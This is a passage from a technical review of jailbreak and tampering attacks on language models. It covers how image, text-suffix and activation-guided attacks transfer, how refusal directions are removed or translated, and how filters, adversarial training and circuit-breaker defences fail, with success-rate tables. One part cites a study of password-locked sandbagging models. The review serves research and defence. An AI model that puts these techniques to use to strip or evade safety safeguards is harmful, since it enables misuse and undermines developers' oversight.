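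The attacks transferred only between near-copies of a model. In one test, two models started from identical weights, and one received extra training data. An image made for the model without the extra data raised the other model's score for harmful detail from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. Further training weakened the effect. An image made for a model after one pass through its training data had little effect on the same model after three passes. Optimising an image against eight near-copies gave almost complete transfer to a ninth, unless the ninth had been trained in two stages instead of one.

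Gupta and colleagues explain this by how these models process pictures. A vision encoder turns the picture into vectors, and a component called a projector converts them into vectors that the language model takes as input. The picture therefore works much like a soft prompt. They found that no two of the models they compared had similar activations just after the projector, even though models with the same language component represented the pictures very similarly by the final layer.

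Two further experiments support this account. In the first, Gupta and colleagues used GCG to optimise text suffixes on pairs of vision-language models, without any images, and tried each suffix on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, and were higher on models with the same language component as those used for optimisation. In the second experiment, they skipped the encoder and projector and optimised the vectors that enter the language model. These attacks transferred, which suggests that the projector was the obstacle to transfer.

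However, the explanation requires counting a picture as a representation-space attack on a vision-language model but a data-space attack on a classifier. Later work suggests that some of the failures came from the method of attack. In *FORCE*, Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025) found that image jailbreaks relied too heavily on features specific to the attacked model, and that reducing this reliance improved transfer, including to closed models. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports strong transfer after limiting the patterns an image could contain and rewarding replies for their meaning instead of their exact words. Images can therefore transfer despite the projector if the search avoids overfitting to one model, although the 2024 failures show that this is difficult.

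### Translating an edit

In the proof, an attacker who knows $Q$ can reproduce the original effect exactly by adding $Q^{-1}\delta$ to the other network. Researchers have done something similar with real models by estimating the map between their activations.

In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) transferred the refusal direction between a standard transformer and Falcon-Mamba, which has no attention heads and passes information from one token to the next through a running state. They ran both models on the same harmful and harmless prompts, fitted a linear map from the source model's activations to the target model's, and applied it to the source model's refusal direction. They then removed the resulting direction from the target model. The table gives the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe reply, according to Llama Guard.

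| Source and target | No edit | Target's own direction removed | Transferred direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B to Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 9.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba to Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5% | 50.5% | 79.0% | 8.0% |
| Mistral 7B to Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 9.5% |
| Falcon-Mamba to Mistral 7B | 26.5% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 27.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B to Falcon3-Mamba | 0.0% | 42.0% | 25.5% | 0.0% |
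| Falcon3-Mamba to Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5% | 51.5% | 55.5% | 2.5% |

The prompts used to fit the map included harmful ones, so a flexible map might have learned where the target's refusal direction was. Bosco and Srinivasan therefore repeated the test with a map that could only rotate the space. Removing the rotated Llama direction from Falcon-Mamba raised the rate to 44.0%, about the same as removing Falcon-Mamba's own. The effect was weaker in some other targets. In RWKV-6, which also works without attention, the rate was 54.7%, but removing a random direction already gave 32.3%.

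The results show that separately trained models can share a refusal direction while using different coordinates. An attacker can't use this to transfer the direction to a closed model, because fitting the map requires the target's activations. An attacker who has those activations can usually compute the target's refusal direction without a source model.

Other ways of translating a vector also require access to the target model's internals. *PRISM* (2026) fits a map from a smaller model to a larger one in the same family using only harmless inputs, but it still needs both models' activations. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits a map using the vectors that turn each model's final activations into tokens, so it needs part of the target's weights. After this conversion, steering vectors from the 1B and 3B Llama 3 models mostly had similar effects on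 the 8B model.

### Text chosen by one model's activations

Activation-guided text attacks don't need a map between the two models' coordinates. The attacker uses activations measured in the source model's coordinates to find a prompt, and the target receives only that prompt. The proof about rotated coordinates therefore doesn't rule out the prompt working on the target.

The best evidence that attacks on representations transfer comes from IRIS, which adds the refusal direction to GCG's loss. Huang and colleagues optimized each suffix for a single request on Llama 3 8B, then tested the suffixes on other open models. Compared with plain GCG, IRIS raised the success rate from 12% to 82% on Vicuna and from 8% to 90% on one version of Mistral 7B, but only from 0% to 8% on Llama 2.

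They also tested the best of 50 suffixes on commercial models, using requests that were not used in the search. The suffix succeeded on 86% of these requests with GPT-3.5, 30% with GPT-4 and 22% with GPT-4o, compared with 20%, 0% and 2% for the best plain GCG suffix. Adding the same activation term to AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts, raised its success rate on GPT-4o from 56% to 76%.

AutoDAN without any activation term did much better on GPT-4o than IRIS with GCG, so the kind of prompt mattered more than the objective for that target. IRIS also changes GCG's target reply, so the refusal direction may not explain all of the improvement. Cakar and colleagues removed the output term but tested their activation-guided suffixes only on Llama 2, so they have no results on transfer.

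Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Before Decoding*, replaced the output objective completely. They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether it will refuse. They then ran AutoDAN's search with the probe's prediction as the score, instead of the probability of an affirmative reply. The search needs no gradients, and it can stop each forward pass partway through the model. The table compares how often the finished prompts worked on other models, with the probe at the tenth layer in each case. The starting template is the handwritten jailbreak that both searches modify.

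| Prompts made on | Tested on | Starting template | Ordinary AutoDAN | Probe-guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3Guard 4B | 4% | 34% | 17% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3.6 27B | 0% | 15% | 10% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | 34% | 61% | 81% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | Qwen 3.6 27B | 0% | 15% | 36% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Llama 3.2 3B | 34% | 66% | 74% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Qwen3Guard 4B | 4% | 27% | 50% |

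The probe-guided prompts transferred better from both Qwen models and worse from Llama. Collu and colleagues suggest that the middle layers capture features of refusal that are less specific to one model, while later layers depend more on how the particular model writes. Consistent with this, prompts made with probes deep in the 27B model transferred less well than those made with probes at the tenth layer.

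In a control experiment, the researchers reversed the score so that the search favoured prompts the probe expected the model to refuse. The attack still succeeded about as often on the two smaller models, so most of its success there evidently came from swapping synonyms and checking the replies. The researchers didn't test whether prompts from the reversed search also transfer, so it isn't clear how much the probe contributed to the higher transfer rates from Qwen3Guard.

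In the same study, Collu and colleagues say that a probe trained on one model can't be used to study another, because the two may represent similar concepts with different geometry. However, the prompts that the probe helped to find can still work on both models.

### Similar models share jailbreaks

Text attacks don't need matching coordinates, but their transfer may still depend on how similar the models' internal representations are. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (originally titled *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*), Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 20 open models with 10,329 prompts, made by applying 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests.

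To compare two models, they recorded activations for 10,000 harmless prompts and listed the 100 nearest neighbours of each prompt in each model. The similarity score is the overlap between the two sets of neighbours:

$$m=\frac{|G\cap G'|}{|G\cup G'|}$$

Here $G$ and $G'$ are the sets of neighbour pairs in the two models. If one model has the pairs AB, AC and BD, and the other has AB, AC and CD, they share two of the four distinct pairs, so the score is 0.5. Rotating a model's activations preserves the distances between them, so it doesn't change the score.

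Across the 380 possible source and target pairs, a jailbreak's strength on the source predicted its success on the target better when the models were more similar. No highly similar pair had weak transfer by this measure, although some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. This relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters. The measure reflects whether the same prompts tend to work on both models, not how many prompts work.

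Angell and colleagues then tried to make models more similar. They trained one model on another's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions and on its own refusals of harmful ones. In the clearest case, training Qwen2.5 14B on replies from Gemma 2 27B raised their similarity score from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs of models they tried, both existing jailbreaks and new GCG suffixes that worked on the trained model then transferred better to the model it imitated.

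The experiment supports Zou and colleagues' suspicion that their suffixes worked on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's replies. It is weaker evidence that shared representations are the cause, because training on another model's replies also makes the two models behave more alike, and according to Gupta and colleagues, similar behaviour is enough for text attacks to transfer. In image classifiers too, ordinary adversarial images can transfer well between closely related architectures that learn similar features, according to *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

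### Could larger models converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It reports that as vision and language models get larger, they measure the distances between items in more similar ways. Gupta and colleagues mention that this convergence could eventually make it possible for a single representation-space attack to work on all models.

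Later work has narrowed the hypothesis. Larger models can score as more similar for purely statistical reasons, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected for this. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the correction removed most of the increase with model size in measures of overall similarity, including one based on how well a rotation aligns two models' representations. The increase remained in measures of local neighbourhoods, so larger models are increasingly similar in which items they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them.

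That kind of convergence would help text attacks transfer more than it would help activation edits. Angell and colleagues' similarity score measures shared neighbours, so if it does predict transfer, larger models may come to share more text jailbreaks. But two models can share neighbours without sharing coordinates, and an attacker who copies a raw vector from one model to another needs the coordinates to match. Edits to activations mostly failed to transfer between Gupta and colleagues' ten image classifiers, even though the classifiers shared an architecture and a dataset and had nearly the same accuracy.

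## Do tests and defences built for one kind of attack cover the other?

Tests and defences built for one kind of attack only partly cover the other. Models that resist text attacks often fail after a little fine-tuning, and the best-known defence trained on perturbed activations can leave a model open to steering. But coverage doesn't depend only on whether an attack changes text or activations. Training on GCG suffixes seems to have protected one model better against steering than against PAIR, even though PAIR, like GCG, changes only text.

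### Testing with text, activations and weights

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, ran 11 attacks on the same set of models. Five attacks change only the input: GCG, AutoPrompt, PAIR, a handwritten prompt, and BEAST, a search that favours probable text. The researchers call the other six "model tampering attacks". Two of these change activations, one at the embeddings and one at layer 5, and four change the weights. Of those four, one deletes the 15% of weights that seem to matter least, and three fine-tune the model, training it a little further on new examples.

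Che and colleagues mostly studied suppressed knowledge rather than refusal. They used eight training methods to suppress Llama 3 8B's knowledge of hazardous biology and saved eight versions of the model with each method, which made 65 models with the addition of a public one. They measured how much each attack raised a model's score on a multiple-choice biology test. Each attack had to work on any question, so a higher score suggests that knowledge had come back, not that the attack had forced one particular answer.

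Results for representation rerouting, a defence explained below, show how much the choice of attack can matter. The original model scored 0.70 on the test, where guessing would score about 0.25. Rerouting lowered the score to 0.26. The best input attack raised it only to 0.28, recovering about 5% of the loss, but the best tampering attack raised it to 0.66, recovering 91%. Someone who tested this model only with text would conclude that the knowledge was almost gone.

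The 0.66 probably comes from fine-tuning, not from an attack on activations. Fine-tuning raised scores by more than 30 percentage points for every method that left the model's other abilities intact. A single training step on 64 harmless biology texts added more than 25 points for six of the eight methods, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The 0.28 may also be too low, because Che and colleagues ran GCG for at most 50 steps, a tenth of the usual number.

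The researchers compared the attacks using principal component analysis, which finds a few combined measures that capture most of the differences between models. Three components captured 89% of the variation in attack success, but would have captured only about 27% if the 11 attacks had been unrelated and equally variable. The five input attacks were especially alike, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97. Attacks mostly grouped by type, and the first component separated fine-tuning on biology texts from everything else. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text behaved more like the input attacks that don't use gradients.

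Models that were more vulnerable to perturbed embeddings or activations also tended to be more vulnerable to text attacks, so the first kind of test helps predict the results of the second. Fine-tuning on biology texts gives something closer to an upper estimate of how well text attacks can do, because the stronger of its two forms did at least as well as the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models.

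Che and colleagues checked this with a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the team could not see. Fine-tuning still matched or beat it on 60 models. But the correlations were weaker, and only two attacks, deleting weights and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, still clearly predicted its success. This suggests that activation attacks may not reliably predict the success of unfamiliar text attacks. The eight versions from each method also come from one training run and resemble each other, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of models.

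### The same tests on models that refuse

There is less evidence on jailbreaks. Che and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine versions of Llama 3 8B, eight with safety training and one that its developer had trained to comply with anything. Every safety-trained model failed under at least one attack. Fine-tuning was especially effective, beating the best of the five text attacks on all eight.

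Here, though, the researchers found no clear correlation between success at tampering and success with those text attacks. Tampering did correlate with Cascade, a private attack that spreads a request over several turns of conversation. Nine models are too few to settle whether the two kinds of success are related, or to give much weight to the finding that three components captured 96% of the variation. For refusal, the study supports fine-tuning as a severe test, but it doesn't establish that a model's resistance to activation attacks predicts its resistance to text attacks.

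Resistance to fine-tuning doesn't guarantee resistance to activation edits. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested safeguards built to withstand fine-tuning. An attacker could still get past them by removing the refusal direction or by writing the start of the model's reply. The paper proposes removing the refusal direction during safety training, and reports that this made both that attack and fine-tuning attacks less successful.

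Newer test suites combine changes to weights with perturbations of activations. *TamperBench* (2026), for example, applies nine tampering attacks, covering both kinds, to 21 open models. It also points out that developers of defences against tampering often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best result under outside testing is several hundred.

### Filtering improbable text

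A perplexity filter acts on the prompt before the model answers it. Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text $x$ of $n$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. The filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold and involves no training.

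Averaging perplexity over a whole prompt can hide a short suffix. If 60 tokens of ordinary text have a perplexity of 20 and a 10-token suffix has a perplexity of 5,000, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 44. A windowed filter avoids this by measuring short stretches separately.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a plain filter and a windowed filter on GCG prompts for five open models. The plain filter missed at most 1% of the prompts. The windowed filter missed none, but it also blocked 9% of ordinary instructions on average.

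Jain and colleagues then assumed an attacker who knows about the filter and adds perplexity to GCG's loss. With a small weight on the new term, nearly all the prompts passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. With a larger weight, the attack did no better than the plain request. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 helped the attacker somewhat, as 52% of the attacks worked on the unprotected model and 32% passed a filter with a 10-token window. They concluded that the text optimisers of the time couldn't keep perplexity low and still make the attack work.

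Later attacks can evade perplexity filters. Greedy Coordinate Diffusion gets its tokens from a model of fluent text, and *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) reports suffixes whose perplexity overlaps with that of ordinary instructions. Filters have improved too. Mura and colleagues set theirs to block only 0.5% of harmless prompts, and it still stopped every GCG attack. It also caught many prompts from PAIR, whose success rate on Qwen 7B fell from 56.6% to 18.9%, because long rewritten prompts often contain a few improbable stretches. The filter barely reduced the success rate of LatentBreak, which only swaps single words.

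Perplexity filters don't catch jailbreaks that people write to sound natural. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested 100 such prompts from public sources on six recent open models. No prompt exceeded the perplexity threshold in any of the 3,000 tests, which covered five thresholds, and 346 of the tests ended in a successful jailbreak. Pratap and colleagues regard this as a mistake in how people deploy the filter, since its designers had said that it wouldn't catch jailbreaks written by people. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of defence in their tests, as four of the six models refused all 100 requests without a filter.

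A filter of this kind detects odd text, whatever objective produced it. It does not protect against activation edits, because the attacker can send the plain request and then change the model's activations. An attacker who controls the software can also leave the filter out.

### Training on GCG suffixes

Adversarial training puts attacks into the training data so that the model learns to refuse them. This is slow with GCG, which took about 20 minutes to produce one suffix for a 7B model on a single A100, a data-centre GPU. *HarmBench* (2024) introduces R2D2, which avoids starting each search from scratch by keeping a pool of 180 attack prompts. Before each update to the model, it improves eight of them with five GCG steps.

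The model then trains on the improved prompts. If $x$ is an attack prompt, $t$ the affirmative opening that GCG is aiming for, and $r$ a fixed refusal, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\left(1-p(t\mid x)\right)-\log p(r\mid x)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{chat}}$$

The first term pushes the model away from GCG's target. It is 2.3 when the target's probability is 90% and 0.1 when it is 10%. The second term makes the refusal more likely, and the third trains the model on ordinary conversations so that it stays useful.

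GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests to a 7B model trained with R2D2, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B. R2D2 helped less against attacks that work differently from GCG, such as PAIR.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, later tested the R2D2 model against other attacks, including two that change its internals. GCG succeeded 7.8% of the time on R2D2 and 88.7% on an ordinary Mistral 7B chat model. The corresponding rates were 30.7% and 73.7% for steering, 46.3% and 92.1% for soft prompts, and 59.9% and 69.5% for PAIR. R2D2 was therefore much harder to steer than the ordinary model, even though its training had not included attacks on its activations, but it was only slightly harder to jailbreak with PAIR.

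The comparison is loose because R2D2's developers started from the base version of Mistral and trained it on UltraChat, an existing set of conversations, so the two models differ in more than the adversarial training. Even so, these figures are hard to explain if the most important factor is whether an attack changes text or activations. R2D2 training may have made the model refuse plain requests more firmly, which would make steering harder, without teaching it to recognise requests disguised in new ways.

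### Training on perturbed activations

Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations instead of the prompt. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* as a way to find failures when nobody knows which input triggers them. For example, a model may misbehave when the prompt contains a hidden trigger phrase. There are too many possible phrases to search them all, but a change to the activations might cause the same behaviour without the phrase.

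The training has two parts that work against each other. An adversary looks for the small change $\delta_i$ that does the most damage, and the model's weights $\theta$ then adjust to make the right reply $y_i$ likely anyway:

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon}\;\mathcal{L}\left(g_\theta\left(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i\right),\,y_i\right)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the part of the model before the perturbed layer, $g_\theta$ is the part after it, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the perturbation $\delta_i$. Ordinary adversarial training has the same form but adds $\delta_i$ to the input.

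Casper and colleagues aim to protect models against unfamiliar inputs, and say explicitly that they aren't trying to stop an attacker who can reach the activations. On an image classifier, their training method improved the balance between ordinary accuracy and resistance to 18 unfamiliar attacks by 68% more than training on perturbed images did. On a text classifier, the advantage was only about 1%. In some settings, both kinds of training made a language model respond more strongly to a hidden trigger.

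Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the adversary a definite goal. Instead of doing any damage it can, it looks for the change that makes a particular harmful reply $\tilde y_i$ most likely:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon}\;\mathcal{L}\left(g_\theta\left(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i\right),\,\tilde y_i\right)$$

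The model then learns to refuse despite the change. In the jailbreak experiments, the adversary could alter four layers, but only at the prompt's tokens.

On Llama 3 8B, refusal training combined with latent adversarial training cut GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 0.9% and PAIR's from 8.9% to 3.3%. With refusal training alone, GCG's rate fell to 3.9% but PAIR's rose to 14.3%. The combined method also trained on perturbed embeddings, so the perturbations at deeper layers may not account for all of the improvement. In a similar experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues on Llama 2, latent adversarial training matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure with over 700 times fewer passes through the model. R2D2 needs more passes because it runs GCG's token search throughout training, whereas latent adversarial training finds its perturbations with ordinary gradient steps.

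All the attacks in these experiments used text. Evidence about activation edits comes from Mishra and colleagues' hardened model, which resisted a simple text attack but was easy to steer. This may seem odd, since the model was trained on perturbed activations.

The limit $\epsilon$ is a likely reason. Suppose a harmful request has a refusal signal of 7, and the model refuses whenever the signal is above 3. An adversary that can move the signal by 5 brings it down to 2, and training then makes the model refuse at 2 as well. An attacker who edits the running model has no such limit and can move the signal by 12, to −5, which is far below any value that occurred in training. The attacker can also edit the reply's activations, which Sheshadri and colleagues' adversary did not.

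*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) develops the method further by dropping the fixed harmful reply, and reports that training then covers a broader range of bad behaviour.

### Rerouting harmful activations

In 2024, Zou, who also led the GCG paper, and colleagues took a different approach. Refusal training teaches a model to turn a request down, but if an attack gets past the refusal, the model can still write the answer. Their method, representation rerouting, tries to disrupt the model as it writes that answer. They call the mechanism a "circuit breaker" because harmful activations should trigger it and cut the reply short.

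The training compares the model with a frozen copy of its original self. Let $h$ be an activation in the original and $h'$ the matching activation in the new model:

$$\mathcal{L}=c_s\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\cos(h_{\text{harmful}},\,h'_{\text{harmful}})\right)+c_r\,\lVert h_{\text{harmless}}-h'_{\text{harmless}}\rVert_2$$

The first term pushes activations for harmful text away from their old direction until the two are perpendicular. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so pushing further doesn't lower the loss. For instance, if the original activation is $(3,4)$, a new activation of $(4,3)$ has a cosine of 0.96 and a high loss, while $(4,-3)$ has a cosine of zero and no loss. The later layers then receive a vector unrelated to the one they need to continue the harmful text, and the model tends to produce nonsense.

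The second term keeps activations for harmless text where they were. Its weight $c_r$ starts at zero and rises during training, while the first term's weight $c_s$ falls by half, so the two are equal at the end. The researchers also removed the requests from many of the harmful examples, leaving only the replies, because they wanted to disrupt harmful answers without damaging the model's existing refusals.

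The researchers expected the defence to work against unseen attacks because the loss depends on harmful content, not on any particular attack. The table gives success rates from their tests, as judged by the HarmBench classifier.

| Attack | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B, rerouted | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B, rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
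| Soft prompt | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Steering | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |

A stronger soft-prompt attack soon weakened the evidence that rerouting covers both kinds of attack. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) changed how the search updates its vectors and where it starts, which raised the success rate to 57.2% on Mistral and 51.7% on Llama. When they also generated 20 replies during each attack and counted the attack as a success if any reply was harmful, the rate reached 100% on both models.

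Part of that last jump came from allowing more tries, but more than half the requests succeeded without the extra tries, so the original test had badly underestimated the attack. Schwinn and Geisler consider soft prompts an unrealistic threat to proprietary models but recommend using them to check robustness claims. The same attack also reached 100% on three models without rerouting.

They didn't repeat the steering test, but *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) gives some support for its result. The paper studied models that perform well only when the prompt contains a password. A fixed activation edit recovered 99% of the hidden ability from an ordinary locked model, but none of it after rerouting. The paper acknowledges that soft prompts optimised for each input still break rerouted models. A fixed edit depends on harmful activations staying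 where the attacker expects them, and rerouting moves them. An attacker who optimises a new prompt for each input can search for their new location.

Fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the hidden ability in that study, whereas Che and colleagues' best tampering attack restored most of the suppressed biology knowledge. The two studies used different tasks and training, so rerouting may be much harder to undo in some settings than in others.

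Activation-guided text attacks get past rerouting more often than GCG does. LatentBreak succeeded on 5.7% of requests to the rerouted Llama and 23.9% to the rerouted Mistral, while Mura and colleagues measured 0.0% and 0.6% for GCG. LatentBreak's rates are close to PAIR's in the table above. PAIR reads no activations, so LatentBreak's advantage over GCG here may come from its readable wording.

### Separating harmful from harmless activations

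Rerouting tells the model where harmful activations shouldn't be, but not where they should go. Simko and colleagues add that with a triplet loss, which compares two distances. If $\bar h'$ is the average of the new model's activations for harmful text, the loss for a harmful example is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\left(d(h'_{\text{harmful}},\,\bar h')-d(h'_{\text{harmful}},\,h_{\text{harmful}})+m\right)$$

The first loss term is zero only when a harmful activation is closer to the harmful average than to its old position by at least a margin $m$. With a margin of 4, an activation at distance 3 from the harmful average and 5 from its old position has a loss of 2, while distances of 2 and 7 give a loss of zero. A matching term keeps harmless activations near their old positions and away from the harmful average. A third term keeps the model's word probabilities on harmless text close to the original ones.

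A model learns little from plain harmful requests that it already refuses. One version of the method therefore inserts a small network between two layers and trains it to change the activations so that the model gives harmful replies. The main model then trains on those harder cases, much as in latent adversarial training.

Simko and colleagues tested their Llama 3 8B models against GCG, its REINFORCE version, and soft prompts. Each cell below gives the attack success rate under the HarmBench classifier, then under a StrongREJECT classifier.

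| Model | GCG | REINFORCE | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.3% / 18.8% | 52.5% / 40.0% | 100% / 90.2% |
| Rerouting | 2.9% / 1.4% | 13.8% / 3.8% | 90.2% / 29.3% |
| Triplet loss | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 65.9% / 12.2% |
| Triplet loss with harder examples | 0% / 0% | 3.8% / 2.5% | 75.6% / 4.9% |

All three defences held up far better against text than against soft prompts, but the size of the gap depends on which judge scores the replies. Simko and colleagues found that the HarmBench classifier often labels a reply based on its first few words. A soft prompt can force a rerouted model to open with an affirmative phrase, and the classifier may still count the reply as a success even if the rest is nonsense. This also affects Schwinn and Geisler's 100% success rate, since they used the same classifier. However, they checked 20 replies by hand and found only one that it had wrongly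 labelled harmful.

According to the paper's summary, the new method lowers the attack success rate from 29% to 5% for soft prompts and from 14% to 0% for REINFORCE. The soft-prompt figures were measured with StrongREJECT and the REINFORCE figures with HarmBench. The two results also come from different versions of the defence, so no single model achieved both. The version that reached 5% still failed on three-quarters of the soft-prompt tests when measured with HarmBench.

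In those tests, Simko and colleagues used 41 requests and counted the best of six attack configurations for each. They didn't try steering at deeper layers, and they warn that more attempts or other attacks on the model's representations could succeed more often.

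## Who can reach a model's internals in practice?

Anyone who can run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, can read and change everything inside it. Users of a closed model such as ChatGPT can normally send it only text or files, so they can't edit its activations and have to use another model to find GCG suffixes. Fine-tuning services and some hosting software give an attacker more access than a chat window does, but less than the weights.

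### What makes two attacks different classes?

A threat model sets out what an attacker wants, what they know, what they can read or change, and what resources they have. Suppose two people want the forged doctor's note. One has an account with a chatbot company, and the other has downloaded an open model. The company can filter the first person's prompts or close the account, but nobody can do either to the second person.

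Two attacks usually count as different classes if they require different access or if defenders have to stop them in different places. A faster way to find the same kind of prompt is normally a new technique within an existing class. The NIST taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) roughly follows this rule. It sorts attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal, such as misuse or a breach of privacy, and then by what the attacker controls. It doesn't sort them by the resources they require, though these often determine which attack someone chooses.

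### Where the official taxonomies put these attacks

Vassilev and colleagues classify GCG as a direct prompting attack, because the attacker is a user who sends the model a prompt. This class includes optimisation-based attacks, which search for inputs that score well on an objective, such as an affirmative opening to the model's reply or similarity to a version of the model fine-tuned to be toxic. Text attacks guided by an activation objective would also fit this definition.

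In the taxonomy, changes to the weights come under "model control", the ability to modify a model's parameters. Using that ability to remove refusals is called "fine-tuning circumvention". The definition is broad enough to include building refusal ablation into the weights, even though this involves no fine-tuning.

Activation edits don't fit neatly into any of the taxonomy's categories, and its index has no entry for activations or representations. Editing activations during a run leaves the parameters unchanged, so it isn't strictly model control. "Source code control", the ability to modify the software, is a closer match, but Vassilev and colleagues list it only for attacks on predictive AI, such as classifiers.

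The *LLM Jailbreak* entry in ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the US non-profit MITRE, covers handwritten prompts, optimised strings of tokens, and changes to the weights, including those used to make the "uncensored" models that people share online. The entry appears to cite Arditi and colleagues' work on the refusal direction as an example of fine-tuning to reduce refusals, though their method needs no fine-tuning.

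Each ATLAS entry describes one step, so a complete attack may involve several. A GCG suffix made on an open model would involve *Full AI Model Access*, *White-Box Optimization* and *LLM Jailbreak*, as would an activation-guided text attack. If the attacker instead edits refusal out of the weights, *Manipulate AI Model* would replace *White-Box Optimization*. MITRE describes *Manipulate AI Model* as giving the attacker a persistent change, so refusal ablation fits that entry well if the attacker builds it into the weights, but only loosely if the attacker reapplies it in each run, even though both methods have the same effect on the model.

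OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ranks ten risks to applications built on language models and released the current edition in August (OWASP, 2026). According to Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing for AI agents, the entry on prompt injection includes input that people can't read, which would cover GCG suffixes. Respan and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) both report that the entry on data and model poisoning now includes "fine-tuning subversion", the use of fine-tuning to remove safety behaviour or add hidden triggers. The previous version of that entry, OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, was mainly about backdoors and biases that an attacker plants in a model other people will use.

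None of OWASP's ten headings refers to activations. "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses" concerns the databases that an application searches for relevant documents or memories, not activations. The list is also written for people who build applications, and editing a private copy of a model isn't an attack on an application.

According to IISD's summary, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment published in February, finds that safeguards are improving but still have significant limitations, and that misuse is harder to prevent and trace for open-weight models.

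### What each kind of access allows

| Access | What the attacker can read | What the attacker can change | GCG and activation-guided text attacks | Activation edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text interface | Replies, sometimes with token probabilities | The prompt | Only with text found on another model | Impossible |
| Downloaded weights | Weights, activations and gradients | Anything in the attacker's copy | Possible | Possible |
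| Stolen weights | Weights, activations and gradients | Anything in the stolen copy | Possible, and the text may also work on the developer's own service | Possible, but only on the stolen copy |
| Fine-tuning service | Replies, sometimes with the training loss | The weights, but only through training examples | Only with text found on another model | Impossible |
| Server that accepts embeddings | Replies | The input vectors | Only with text found on a separate copy or another model | Soft prompts only |

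Vassilev and colleagues note that some services return token log probabilities, which an attacker can use to check whether an affirmative opening is becoming more likely. Greedy Coordinate Diffusion, for example, can measure GCG's loss from output probabilities alone. Chat services don't normally return activations, so an attacker with an activation objective has to run the search on another model. Withholding the probabilities, which Vassilev and colleagues mention as a possible defence, would make output objectives harder to use as well.

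### Open weights

A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Adam Hadley, writing in the West Point counterterrorism journal *CTC Sentinel* (2026), lists cost, privacy, legal compliance and control among the reasons organisations choose open models.

If a company runs an open model behind its product, its customers can only send text, but an attacker can download the same model and use its gradients to find an adversarial suffix. The attacker then relies much less on transfer between different models than when attacking a closed model. The suffix may still fail if the company has fine-tuned the model, added instructions or put a filter in front of it. Even so, suffixes made on one Qwen3 model worked far more often on other Qwen3 models than on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, so having the same model or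 a closely related one gives an attacker an advantage. The attacker still can't edit activations in the company's copy, because the company controls the software that runs it.

Anyone who has the weights also needs hardware that can run them. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. Hadley calls this a logistical barrier, not a safety property. Someone with enough hardware could remove the model's refusals and rent out access to the modified model.

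### Stolen weights and partial copies

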